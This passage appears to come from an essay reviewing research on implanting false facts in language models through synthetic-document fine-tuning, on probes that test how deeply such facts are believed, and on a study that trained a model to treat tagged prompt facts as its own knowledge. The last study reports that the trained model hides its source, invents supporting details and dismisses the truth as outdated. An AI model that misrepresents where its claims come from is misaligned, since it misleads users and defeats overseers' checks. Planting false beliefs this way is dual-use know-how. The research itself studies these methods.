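Lampinen and colleagues put the facts in the model's context and had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data gave nearly perfect reversals for the celebrities, and in many of the other tests it worked better than putting the facts in the context. This is close to the phase that Karpathy says models lack, in which a model would go over what had happened, generate new data from it and train on that data. The finding also suggests that people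 may get more from a conversation than a model does partly because they work out some of its implications at the time.

### How deep an implanted fact goes

A claim can be in the weights without behaving much like a belief. The best measure of when it does comes from Slocum and colleagues, who tested false facts such as the 450°F cake. They compared prompts with a recent method for editing facts directly in the weights and with synthetic document fine-tuning. In the latter, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook pages and other documents that take the false fact for granted, and the researchers train the target model on them. They normally used 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web pages.

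Direct editing did badly throughout, often instilling one consequence of a fact without the rest. Models trained on varied documents used the facts about as widely as prompted models did. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions as well as those trained on varied documents, but used the fact much less in other contexts.

Prompted and trained-in facts differed most under pressure. The instruction that had made prompted models give up the facts only slightly weakened trained models' belief in them. In debates, trained models often tried to convert their opponent. In a test of six facts with Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, also made almost no difference.

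The training worked less well for implausible facts. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. A good example of an in-between belief comes from a model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. It used this law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as the mistake when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

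An ordinary truth probe mostly classified the false claims as true and the original facts as false, except for the most absurd claims. But it did the same for facts supplied in the prompt, which models give up easily, so passing this test is weak evidence that a model holds a belief deeply.

For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell true from false across these and 20 other subjects. They tested each probe on a subject it hadn't seen. The probes classified most of the false facts as false, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before then. The probes' successes don't prove that the model disbelieved those facts, because the false documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and a probe could have detected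 that instead.

On these measures, a plausible false claim that a model learned from many varied documents behaves much like a standing belief, because it lasts between sessions and the model uses it without a reminder. But the test of robustness does not fit well with Helton's argument. Slocum and colleagues take it as a sign of depth when a model maintains a claim against good arguments. Helton's argument depends on whether the model *could* give the claim up if the evidence were strong enough. A model that never did would be in Sheryl's position. A better test would vary the quality of the objections, since a believer should give up a claim when shown proof but not when merely pressured.

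### Training a model to believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combine the two routes. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put a false fact that the model had never seen in training in the tag, and checked whether the model would treat it as something it already knew.

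A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. The original model often went along with the fact but nearly always said where it came from, so it scored 0.09 on simple questions. After training on 100 facts, the score for new facts was 0.65, and after 10,000 it was 0.86. The trained model also made up supporting details and dismissed the truth as outdated.

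A further round of training rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and raised the score again. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may have taught the model not to mention its source without changing how much it believed the fact. So they also looked for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in a readout of the model's middle layers. In the original model, these words came up much more for false facts than for true ones. In the trained model, even before the extra round, they came up no more often for a false fact in the tag than for a true one.

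The belief was still shallower than one trained in directly. When a user said that reliable sources disagreed, the model backed down more often than models trained on documents about that one fact. It was also more likely to cite the prompt for events after its original training data ended, perhaps because it had no other knowledge to connect them to.

Training had changed the weights so that the model treated whatever was in the tag as known, while the particular fact was only in the context. Sutradhar and Roger chose their training settings to keep the model from learning even the facts used in training, and without the tag it believed those facts no more than it had at the start. A new fact in the tag could thus act as a standing belief for one session, although nothing about it had entered the weights.
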